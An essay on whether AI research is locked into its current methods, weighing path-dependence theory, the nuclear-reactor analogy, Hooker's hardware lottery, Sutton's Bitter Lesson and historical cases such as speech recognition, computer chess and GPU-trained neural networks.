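In 1998 Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets had no empirical support, but they added that less is known about settings outside markets. AI research takes place in both. A company that corrects a mistaken choice of method can earn money from it, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. A university group that corrects one may earn citations, and a funding committee gains nothing, so there is less reason to presume that academic research corrects itself.

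The cases of poor foresight that Arthur's defenders emphasise are second-degree, and Puffert reports that David considered the third-degree category incoherent. Second-degree lock-in is also the most plausible kind for AI, because untried methods are so hard to judge. A forecaster needs to know whether a better method is within reach now and what switching to it would take. Whether people in 2015 could have known better hardly matters for that purpose.

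David's *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* also applies the idea to the critics, suggesting that economists resist the historical approach because of their own sunk costs. Perhaps some did, but the critics had also re-examined the keyboard experiments and found them weak. Anyone whose idea a research field has rejected can claim that the field is locked in, and advocates of neglected AI methods have the same motive to do so.

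### The reactor analogy

Writers on AI, including Klinger and colleagues, often cite nuclear power as a precedent for lock-in. The standard source is Robin Cowan's 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors*. Most of the world's reactors are light-water designs, which use ordinary water as the coolant. The US Navy had developed such reactors for submarines, and they were then used in power stations because they already worked.

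Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts Cowan's account that gas-cooled reactors looked set to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and that the choice of light water depended largely on factors outside the technology. *Path dependence* (2011), a blog post, calls the case for lock-in reasonable but insists on asking the questions that Liebowitz and Margolis raised, starting with whether the choice was inferior.

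*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, gives the main evidence that the US choice of light-water reactors was not lock-in. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge, built and tested several kinds of reactor. Heavy-water, fast-breeder, sodium-graphite and organic-moderated designs failed in the United States mainly because light-water reactors ran more cheaply and reliably in both experiments and demonstration plants. The agency concentrated on light water after the alternatives failed in the second round of demonstrations. This looks like a preference based on trials.

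But American utilities had little chance to check the agency's choice. They ordered all their commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975. When the first full-scale plants were running, around 1969, utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity with almost no information on real costs. General Electric and Westinghouse had sold early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so light-water reactors looked cheaper than they were.

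If the Navy's work had already given light water a head start, the trials did not compare equally developed designs either. Light water could then have won an honest comparison because it had more development behind it, as in Arthur's slow-starter example, or because it was the better design. To tell which, someone would have to know how the rivals would have performed after the same investment, and no one does.

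Later behaviour is no easier to interpret. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the developers of Nuward, a small French reactor, redesigned it around proven components after talking to utilities. Utilities would ask for proven components whether they were locked in by past choices or valued reliability.

David's conditions leave out the role of political and financial commitments. *Entrapment in large technology systems* attributes the survival of THORP, a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, partly to political promises. Risky projects can't start without commitments from financiers and governments, but those commitments can keep an inferior technology going long after people should have dropped it.

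AI researchers can test many alternatives that reactor engineers could only argue about. A demonstration reactor takes years and a national budget, whereas a small research group can train two small models by different methods within days. Comparing methods at frontier scale, however, is closer in time and expense to building a reactor.

### Did chance choose the method?

Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, complain that scholars use one term both for a self-reinforcing process and for the stuck state it may lead to. They propose a stricter test with four requirements. The starting conditions must be too weak to decide the outcome. Chance events, which they define as "unpredictable, non-purposive and somewhat random", must then select a path. The path must reinforce itself, and it must persist unless an outside shock disturbs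 it.

Some cases of lock-in fail this test. In Arthur's slow-starter example, the weaker technology wins every time, so chance plays no part. *Chance and necessity revisited*, an earlier conference paper by Vergne, describes that example as lock-in without path dependence. AI research could likewise be stuck with large neural networks even if cheaper computing, rather than chance, led researchers to them. Vergne and Durand's conditions are therefore better suited to studying how the field came to rely on these networks than whether it can switch to other methods.

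Chance is also very hard to demonstrate. Vergne points out that two competing technologies always differ in some respect, so a sceptic can always attribute the winner's lead to that difference instead of luck. Arthur thought that VHS and Beta were alike in price, launch date and early market share, so luck must have decided the winner. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that VHS tapes recorded for longer, which buyers in the 1970s cared about. Checking every such explanation quickly becomes impossible. With only five differences, a statistical model that also allows for interactions between pairs needs 15 variables, and there is usually only one historical case.

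More data makes it easier to tell lock-in from preference, but doesn't settle the question. In *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, Fourie looked for path dependence in academic citations. The patterns fit a process in which early success brings more success, and differences in quality alone can't easily explain them. Even so, Fourie can't rule out that the successful papers were better in ways the data don't record. A popular AI method may also be better in ways the data don't record.

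Claims that the world ended up with an inferior option have a related weakness. Even if an early accident had gone the other way, later accidents might still have made the same technology dominant. Vergne therefore argues that we can say at most that a different past might have left us better off.

### Purpose, time and the making of paths

Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, reject the requirement of chance. Vergne and Durand cite the "good fortune" that brought the transistor pioneer William Shockley back to Palo Alto in the 1950s. But Shockley had tried and failed to find suitable investors on the East Coast, and Frederick Terman at Stanford was determined to build an electronics industry nearby, so neither was acting at random. Similarly, Pfizer developed Viagra after noticing an unexpected effect of a blood-pressure drug, and Garud and colleagues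 argue that an outsider cannot tell whether the company was lucky or was looking for such effects.

David's older definition avoids most of this difficulty. Arthur defines small historical events as those that an observer could not have known about in advance, while David means only that the present would be different if certain earlier events had been different. Deliberate decisions can be accidents in David's sense if they could easily have gone another way. This suits AI better, because the events that people cite as turning points in its history are mostly deliberate actions.

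Whether a field looks locked in also depends on the period an observer chooses. Home video looked locked into VHS until the DVD replaced it. Garud and colleagues ask how anyone can tell a lasting state from a transitory one, and nobody can without setting a date. "The field is locked into transformers" is too vague to test, but it becomes testable if restated as "Most frontier models will still be pure transformers three years after a rival matches them on half the compute."

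Garud and colleagues also think people can make new paths, which they call path creation. Sun Microsystems set out to start a self-reinforcing cycle around its Java software. Microsoft ignored Java in public, then adopted it to "poison" it. Companies can also set up internal checks that challenge their assumptions before they get stuck. Insiders may have arranged what looks like an external shock, as when a firm in trouble invites a turnaround expert.

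This usefully corrects accounts in which increasing returns simply happen to AI companies, since some companies work hard to produce them. But Garud and colleagues regard every lock-in as provisional, and if that were applied without exception, no evidence could show that a field was stuck. A field that took fifteen years to adopt a better method would have lost a lot of progress, even if someone's efforts eventually led it to switch.

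### Case studies or experiments

Because of these problems, Vergne and Durand recommend that researchers rely less on historical case studies and more on simulations, laboratory experiments and counterfactual analysis. Vergne explains that in a simulation, the researcher knows which events were random because a random-number generator produced them. The researcher can also set the end date in advance, rerun the process with different random events, and compare the simulated outcomes instead of guessing at one that never happened.

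Garud and colleagues reply that this only moves the judgement somewhere else. The researcher still decides where the process starts, how long it runs, how strongly success reinforces itself, and what counts as an outside shock. A process that looks independent of history in the simulation may depend on it in the real world because of events the model left out.

Garud and colleagues are right that these choices are subjective, but in a simulation they are explicit, and a critic can change one and run it again. Cowan's study can't be tested this way, because no one can rerun the 1950s without the submarine programme. Garud and colleagues also sensibly advise studying events through records made at the time, because any sequence looks inevitable afterwards.

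AI researchers can compare competing methods unusually directly by training them with the same amount of compute. The result shows which method works better after the development each has actually received. It doesn't show whether the field would have made other choices had its history gone differently, because testing that would require repeating the research as well as the training runs.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

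The table restates the criteria as observations people could make about AI. People have to apply the table separately to architecture, learning method, reliance on scale and hardware. The last column lists results that fit all three explanations and so can't support one over another.

| Evidence | Lock-in predicts | Preference predicts | Necessity predicts | Fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
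| Comparisons at equal compute | A neglected method does as well or better, or does so once researchers have developed it | The established method stays ahead even after researchers develop its rivals | Rivals may match it, but none does so with far less compute | An undeveloped rival loses at small scale |
| Response to scarce compute | Groups stay with the current method even when another would give them more | Groups move to whatever gives the best results for the compute they have | Groups fall behind whatever method they try | Groups make existing methods somewhat cheaper |
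| Speed of switching | Better methods spread slowly if they need new tools, skills or chips | Better methods spread quickly once the gain exceeds the cost of switching | Methods may change quickly, but the compute needed for a given result stays high | Nobody switches, and nobody has demonstrated a better method |
| Reuse of capital | Laboratories replace old chips with the same kind even when another kind would serve them better | Laboratories buy whatever suits the best method when old chips need replacing | New methods need data centres about as large as before | Laboratories keep using chips they have already paid for |
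| Words and actions | Researchers rate another method higher but won't move unless others do | Researchers work on what they rate highest and move when they change their minds | Researchers who leave for another method soon need as much compute | Researchers say they use what works best |

Equal-compute comparisons need several model sizes. Suppose the established method follows the scaling law with a = 1 and b = 0.15, and a rival has the same E but a = 1.3 and b = 0.2. At 10 units of compute, the rival's error above E is 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the established method. At 1,000 units it is 0.33, compared with 0.35. The rival overtakes the established method at about 190 units. A researcher who tested only small models would wrongly report a clear win for the established method, while one who measured how quickly each method improved with compute might predict the crossing.

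The methods a group uses when it is short of compute are weaker evidence than they seem, because such a group is often short of people and time as well, and developing a new method takes both. If it keeps using small transformers, it may prefer them, or it may lack the people and time to look for an alternative. A group with many researchers and few chips provides better evidence.

The speed of switching is most informative when two improvements of similar value spread at different rates. If one fits existing software and reaches every laboratory within months, while the other needs new chips or unfamiliar mathematics and takes years, something other than performance explains the difference. The delay alone does not prove lock-in, since the slower improvement may also take more money and effort to adopt. Observers would have to account for that before comparing the two.

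Lock-in to capital equipment is easiest to test for when the equipment needs replacing. Suppose a laboratory can run the chips it owns for 40 per unit of work. A new system would cost 60, including purchase and software rewriting, and new chips of the old kind would cost 80. The laboratory should keep its old chips for now, which Liebowitz and Margolis would class as harmless first-degree path dependence. When the chips wear out, it should buy the new system. If it pays 80 for more of the old kind instead, lock-in becomes a serious explanation.

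The necessity explanation needs a number before anyone can test it. Better algorithms have already reduced the compute needed for a given result, so the explanation cannot mean that the requirement never falls. One testable version would be that no method outside the current path can match a frontier model with less than a tenth of the compute that the best transformer of the day would need. One working counterexample would refute it. Failed attempts would make it more plausible without proving it, and they would be weaker evidence if the researchers had few resources.

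Researchers' statements are informative only if they answer a specific question. A researcher who gives a neglected method a one-in-ten chance of success may sensibly work on something else, so admiring a method without working on it is not evidence of lock-in. It is more useful to ask researchers whether they would switch to the method if their colleagues did. Garud and colleagues mention what economists call the penguin effect, in which everyone would prefer to move to a new state but nobody does. If many researchers said they would switch with their colleagues but not alone, that would be hard to explain as preference.

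## Historical cases from AI research

AI researchers have changed their dominant method several times since the 1950s. Some writers emphasise how long the field neglected neural networks, while others emphasise how completely it eventually adopted them. Many of the examples on both sides come from two essays, one by Sara Hooker and one by Richard Sutton.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can fail because a single requirement is missing, and Hooker thinks that in AI this has often been suitable hardware.

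The earliest example is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in 1837. In theory, users could have programmed it to carry out any calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because it was hard to make parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when they could build with vacuum tubes already in use for radio and radar. The delay wasn't lock-in, because nobody was committed to a rival design that Babbage's would have had to replace.

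Hooker's example from software is closer to lock-in. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic: programmers wrote knowledge down as facts and logical rules. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited this work, and the field expected students to master at least one. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, and Hooker finds no clearly suitable language for them before Matlab appeared in 1992. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the tools so well. But the methods also shaped the tools, since John McCarthy designed LISP for symbolic AI.

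### Why neural networks waited for graphics chips

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until about 2012. Hooker attributes the delay largely to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers.

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so processing a single example takes a million multiplications, and the results must then be added up. None of the 1,000 outputs depends on the others, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could calculate them all at once. A CPU mostly executed its instructions one at a time and fetched its numbers through a single channel to memory. Networks with many layers soon used up that channel's capacity, which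 made training them impractical.

Researchers had argued for parallel hardware since the early 1980s, but chip makers had little reason to supply it. CPUs became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so a specialised chip risked falling behind the next ordinary one before it earned back its cost. According to Hooker, some of the unusual machines people built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's "fifth generation" computers, were better suited to LISP and Prolog than to neural networks. A few neural-network chips appeared in the 1990s, but they had too few customers to stay on the market.

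Video games created the market for graphics chips (GPUs). These chips do the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and a layer of a neural network requires much the same kind of computation. Researchers were already running networks on GPUs by the mid-2000s. According to Hooker, a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

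The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

This depended on very large datasets as well as graphics chips. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, stresses that such datasets became available only around 2010. ImageNet's creators recruited some 49,000 people online to help label its millions of pictures. Without that work, faster training would have helped much less, which may partly explain why the GPU experiments of the mid-2000s did not win over the field.

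Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs a "hardware fluke". In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe it as more deliberate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bet on making graphics chips programmable so they could do more than draw pictures. Both accounts can be right, since Nvidia chose to widen the uses of its chips but neural-network researchers had no part in creating the games market that paid for the chips.

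### Chips designed for deep learning

Hooker's prediction about specialised chips is the part of the essay most relevant to lock-in today. As improvements in ordinary CPUs slowed, chip makers turned to specialised designs, which favour the networks that companies already use. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore choose safe targets such as matrix multiplication.

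A method that relies on operations the available chips run slowly starts at a disadvantage. Suppose a new method needs only a fifth as many operations as the standard one to reach the same accuracy, but the chips run those operations at one twenty-fifth of the speed. Training then takes five times as long. A laboratory that chooses methods by training time or cost will reject the new one, even though it might have been cheaper on a chip designed for it.

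Hooker's example is the capsule network, a computer vision design intended to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form wholes. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that capsule networks were hard to train on specialised hardware because their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Departing from the standard design therefore slowed training. Hooker deliberately leaves open whether capsule networks would have been worth the extra training time, acknowledging that it is hard to model how an idea would have done on different hardware.

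The SIGARCH post describes a loop in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build even more specialised chips for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that this loop can speed progress by concentrating effort on approaches that already run well. Like the post, it also warns that chips designed around transformers could push other ideas aside.

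Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market to build for. Chips have already adapted to some methods. In 2020 Hooker expected new chips to support compression methods that existing chips handled badly, such as storing weights with fewer digits. Low-precision arithmetic has since become one of the main sources of speed in AI chips. But it made existing networks cheaper to run, so chipmakers already had customers for it. It would be much harder to persuade them to support a method without users.

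In 2020, Hooker also doubted that scaling could continue, comparing it to building a ladder to the moon. One piece of evidence was that an image network with 41.1 million parameters reached only 80 percent accuracy, compared with 78.8 percent for one with 21.8 million. But the larger network's error was about 6 percent lower, roughly the gain a scaling law predicts from a doubling, so this was weak evidence that the gains from scaling were running out. Frontier training runs have since grown enormously, and capability has kept rising. Hooker's argument about tools doesn't depend on this doubt and has held up better.

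### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) instead concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same money buys less than three times as much computation at the end of a three-year project, so building in expert knowledge may well be the quickest way to improve a system in that time. After twenty years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much, and the expert knowledge matters much less.

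Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that combined search and learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later replaced the statistical methods. In vision, researchers looked for edges and other hand-chosen features until convolutional networks learned better ones from data.

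The pattern has continued since 2019. Convolutional networks build in some knowledge of images by checking for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. Transformers build in less, and by 2022 they had overtaken convolutional networks on the main image benchmark, though not all of their lead came from the architecture.

Sutton's cases compare general methods with hand-built knowledge rather than with other general methods, so they can't show whether transformers beat recurrent networks on merit or whether backpropagation is the best way to learn. They support reliance on growing compute but provide almost no evidence about the other three levels at which AI might be locked in. Sutton also chose fields where compute-intensive methods succeeded and did not count projects that used a lot of compute and failed.

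Hooker answers Sutton more directly in a newer essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach summarises in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. The essay lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Both are transformers, so, as with DeepSeek, the gain came within the dominant method.

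### Where the two readings come apart

Both essays rely on the revival of neural networks, and they are largely compatible. Sutton explains where the field ended up, and Hooker explains why it took so long. Sutton and Hooker would disagree about whether neural networks needed more computation of any kind or a particular kind of machine. Hinton supports Sutton's view in an interview that MacKenzie quotes. He says that rival methods had worked slightly better for years and that his group assumed its algorithms were wrong, but "it was mainly a question of scale". Google's cat project also supports Sutton's view, since it succeeded on CPUs. But it took 16,000 cores, which few university groups could have afforded, and without graphics chips the revival would probably have come later.

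Hooker's own history shows that tools can explain only so much. Symbolic AI had the programming languages, some of the special machines and decades of attention, and it still lost. Good tools may keep a method popular for a long time, but they did not make this one work. If deep learning had won mainly because of its hardware, one would expect symbolic AI to have done better while its own tools were favoured.

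The evidence would clearly favour Hooker if a neglected method did better than the standard one for the same number of operations and lost only because chips run it slowly. If neglected methods generally do worse per operation as well, Sutton's reading is better, because chips that ran them faster would not change the ranking. The evidence on capsule networks is about speed, so it doesn't settle the matter.

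The two authors agree more about whether fields get stuck than their followers tend to suggest. Sutton describes researchers with "psychological commitments" to their approach and chess programmers who dismissed a method even after it had won. That is hard to reconcile with an explanation based simply on preference. In Sutton's history, however, the methods that held researchers back used little compute.

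### Speech recognition and the cost of a new idea

The hidden Markov model was the statistical method that won in speech recognition. It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of sounds. Each state has some probability of following the one before it, and some probability of producing a given slice of audio. The recogniser searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced the recording. Sutton counts these models as a victory for computation, but by the 1990s some researchers saw them as an obstacle.

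Speech recognition researchers judged their systems by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that this measure suppressed innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any sufficiently new idea would make them worse at first, and people would drop it. Bourlard compared the situation to a local minimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution exists further away. The paper included examples of work that raised the error rate at first but eventually improved recognition. In one case the rate rose to 130 percent, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

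Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) made the case in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, a 27-page article in a leading journal, and the same volume carried Flanagan's *Comments on 'Towards increasing speech recognition error rates'* (1996). Researchers in the field therefore had every chance to hear the argument. Speech recognition also had plenty of room to improve. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud in quiet conditions.

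A rival technique already existed. Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994) used a neural network in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* to estimate how well each slice of audio matched each state, and left the rest of the hidden Markov model in place. Bourlard and Morgan reported in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* that fairly simple networks could do this job. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues then tried the approach on broadcast news in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* and studied how network size and the amount of training data interacted. Most of the field kept its existing systems until the early 2010s, when much larger networks took over the job of matching audio to states. Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model altogether.

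The delay of nearly twenty years fits Bourlard's diagnosis and resembles Arthur's slow-starter example, in which everyone sensibly picks whatever works best today. It also fits a preference explanation. The networks of the 1990s were small, and if they offered little improvement over well-tuned systems, most groups were right to wait until larger ones became affordable. To decide between these explanations, one would want to know whether a large network trained on the data and machines of, say, 2003 would have outperformed the existing systems. If so, the field's habits delayed its progress by years.

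Two of the three people who made the complaint in 1996 had also worked on the rival method. They turned out to be right about neural networks, which is why people remember the case, but nobody has counted the researchers who made the same complaint on behalf of ideas that never worked. How the change happened may be more instructive. A neural network could replace one part of an existing recogniser, so a group could try it without giving up everything else it had built, and this probably made the switch much easier.

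### Computer chess and the wrong question

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, covers the history of computer chess that Sutton treats as a triumph, but judges the outcome much less favorably. The title comes from a remark that chess was to AI what the fruit fly was to genetics, a simple system that could teach general lessons.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to play chess. A "Type-A" program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while a "Type-B" program, more like a human player, follows only the promising ones. Shannon preferred Type B but described only Type A in detail, using the minimax algorithm. Suppose White can move a pawn or a knight. After the pawn move, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 or −5 to White, and after the knight move, +1 or +2. Minimax assumes that Black will choose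 the reply that is worst for White, so the pawn move is worth −5, the knight move is worth +1, and the program moves the knight. With a refinement called alpha–beta pruning, a program that examines the knight move first can abandon the pawn move as soon as it finds the −5.

A chess position has 38 legal moves on average, so looking four turns ahead without pruning means considering about 2 million positions, and six turns about 3 billion. Every faster computer therefore made a minimax program stronger without any new ideas. The algorithm was also easy to write and hard to break. Chess already had tournaments and a numerical rating system, so researchers could demonstrate progress every year, which helped when AI funding was falling. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B.

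Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had 480 chips custom-made for chess and examined 200 million positions per second. Many AI researchers were unimpressed, because they learned little from it about how people play chess or how to solve any other problem. McCarthy compared computer chess researchers to geneticists who had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, and wrote that "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

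Minimax was the right choice for winning at chess, so its success looks like preference rather than lock-in if that was the goal, but tournaments rewarded the wrong work if the goal was to learn about intelligence. On Ensmenger's account, the field was stuck mainly with its measure of success, and the algorithm stayed because it did well on that measure. This case is stronger for chess programming than for AI as a whole. Most AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s worked on other kinds of symbolic systems, and it is hard to say how many of them would have done something more useful if chess had been less popular.

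Another game, Go, helped the field move away from brute-force search. When Ensmenger wrote, the best Go programs played only at the level of advanced amateurs, because Go has far too many possible moves for that method. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, a victory that the Computer History Museum treats as a sign of the new era of deep learning. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks to select which ones to examine. This is close to the Type-B approach that Shannon preferred in 1950, except that AlphaGo learned how to select moves by training on a very large number of games.

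### How far the past switches count against lock-in

AI research has moved away from dominant methods before, but how long this took has varied a great deal.

| Change of method | Early working version | Widely dominant | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks in vision | 1989 | 2015 | 26 years |
| Neural networks in speech recognition | 1994 or earlier | Early 2010s | Nearly 20 years |
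| Transformers in language, then vision | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |

Transformers spread the fastest of these methods, and only they suited the field's chips and software from the start. Hooker's argument would predict this. But transformers, unlike convolutional networks, also performed very well soon after their invention, so the preference explanation would predict their fast spread too.

The gaps also look different when measured from the first demonstration that the new method is better. In vision, that was AlexNet's win in 2012, and deep learning had replaced most other methods by about 2015. Three years is fast for a research field that had to learn new mathematics and buy new equipment. Most of the 26 years passed before anyone could produce a convincing result. If AI was ever locked in, getting a convincing result from an alternative method was much harder than persuading people afterwards.

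There are two reasons not to project this record forward. The first is that every change in the table, like the earlier ones in Sutton's essay, led to methods that used more computation. Cheaper computing helped the new method each time. The record is good evidence that researchers will give up an architecture, and some evidence that they will give up a whole approach to AI, but it includes no case of a field moving away from reliance on compute. Either no method that relied less on compute was ever good enough, as the preference and necessity explanations imply, or the field never developed one far enough to find out.

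The other reason is how much computing a convincing result requires. AlexNet trained for less than six days on two gaming cards, which could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^18 operations in that time. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 500 million times larger. MacKenzie notes that a typical project still used no more than about eight graphics chips around 2014, whereas Morgan Stanley's analysts expect the world to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. A small group can now repeat AlexNet's training on one modern AI chip in about an hour, so early tests of new ideas are cheaper than ever. But beating a frontier language model today may take a data centre, whereas two gaming cards were enough to beat the best system in the world in 2012.

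## Counterfactual histories of AI

Neural networks succeeded only after a long delay, and AI research might look different today if graphics chips had arrived ten years later or if funders had supported neural networks more in the 1970s. Anyone who calls the field path dependent is implicitly making a counterfactual claim, that a different past would have led researchers to different methods.

### What makes a counterfactual informative

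Durand and Vaara (2009), in *Causation, counterfactuals, and competitive advantage*, recommend counterfactual history as a way to study path dependence. They were writing about why some firms do better than others, but the method also applies to the history of AI. A what-if question is most informative when it changes one small thing that could easily have gone differently, gives a mechanism that links the change to the outcome, and implies something people can check. One such question is "What if Nvidia had not released a general programming language for its graphics chips in 2007?" The question "What if the field had taken symbolic AI more seriously?" is less informative because it doesn't specify who would have done what.

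Historians disagree about how plausible a counterfactual change has to be. Virmajoki (2024) argues in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* that historians worry about this too much. They can stipulate a change, as an experimenter would, if they specify exactly what is different and leave everything else alone. The economic historian Robert Fogel modelled the American economy without railways and concluded that little would have been different. His model was useful for measuring what railways contributed, even though it was unlikely that nobody would have built any.

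Plausibility matters more for judging contingency, which Virmajoki treats as sensitivity to small changes. Arthur Eddington's observation of the sun bending starlight during the 1919 solar eclipse was highly contingent, because clouds would have prevented it. It is much harder to work out how physics would have developed without that observation. Virmajoki sees tracing the consequences of a change as the main difficulty, because every step relies on some general principle that critics can dispute.

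### Deep learning without video games

Hooker describes graphics chips as a fluke, which suggests the best-known counterfactual in AI. Without a market for video games, there would have been no cheap parallel chips and perhaps no revival of neural networks in 2012. This counterfactual concerns the hardware level of the path directly and the learning method indirectly.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained plain neural networks on a gaming graphics card using backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm". Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, beating more complicated methods. Training took about 114 hours. The card ran the main calculations about 40 times as fast as a CPU, so the same training on a CPU would have taken around six months.

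Without graphics chips, researchers could have waited for ordinary processors to become 40 times faster. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, which implies a wait of five to eight years. They also report that single CPU cores had become at least 20 times faster in a little over a decade, which implies a wait of up to about fifteen years. Rich organisations could have started sooner, as Google did when it trained its cat-recognising network on CPUs alone. Engineers might also have revived the kind of neural-network chip that failed to sell in the 1990s.

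These figures suggest that without video games, deep learning would probably still have arrived, but later. A long delay could have changed the outcome if a rival method had become entrenched in the meantime. The leading candidate was the support vector machine, which separates categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. But Catanzaro et al., in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, used graphics chips to train support vector machines 9 to 35 times as fast as standard software did on a CPU. Support vector machines gained a similar speed-up and still lost to deep learning, so the chips can't be the whole explanation. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also calls the hardware explanation incomplete, citing the many other innovations behind the breakthrough of 2010 to 2012.

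### Who first used graphics chips for neural networks

Independent discovery is a way to test how much depended on particular people. If several groups take the same step at about the same time without knowing of one another, someone would probably have taken it even if one of those groups had never existed.

This happened with neural networks on graphics chips. A Microsoft patent application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, first filed on 9 December 2003, described how to do it (*System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*). Four weeks later, on 6 January 2004, a journal received *GPU implementation of neural networks* by Oh and Jung (2004), two researchers at Soongsil University in Seoul who had made a text-detection system run 20 times as fast on a gaming card. They are very unlikely to have copied an unpublished patent filing from the month before.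 Gauntt (2010) describes other early versions by Bohn and, also in 2004, by Rolfes.

More groups followed. Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland cite a 2005 convolutional network that ran on a graphics chip, and a 2009 one that ran about a hundred times as fast on a graphics chip as on a CPU. Lopes and Ribeiro did similar work in Portugal, described in *Stochastic GPU-Based Multithread Implementation of Multiple Back-Propagation*. These later groups are weaker evidence of independent discovery because they could read the earlier papers. From 2007 they could also use CUDA, Nvidia's general programming language for its chips. Before that, programmers had to rewrite every calculation as a set of drawing operations.

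Once programmable graphics chips were on sale, the move to them therefore depended less on chance than the word "fluke" suggests. But all these groups depended on the same chips, so their agreement doesn't show that the chips would have existed without video games.

It is also weak evidence of how soon other researchers would follow. According to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), the broader AI community did not expect graphics chips to become so important for deep learning, and the organiser of the 2012 ImageNet contest called the result an "unexpected outcome". Wide adoption came about eight years after the first working versions. With different people or a different contest, it might well have come sooner or later.

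### Rerunning 1989 with modern methods

The effect of better methods on old hardware is easier to study because people can run the experiment. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Karpathy believed the original images were lost and used shrunken ones from a later collection, so the rerun is approximate.

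Karpathy then made four cumulative changes, using methods that researchers had developed or popularised since 1989. He first switched to an error measure better suited to choosing between categories, then adopted AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Third, he created extra training examples by shifting images by up to a pixel. His last change was to add dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training to discourage memorising, and to use a simpler formula for each neuron's output.

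| Version | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rerun | 7,291 | 82 | 4.09% |
| New error measure | 7,291 | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW added | 7,291 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Shifted images added | 7,291 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler neurons added | 7,291 | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 54 | 2.74% |
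| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

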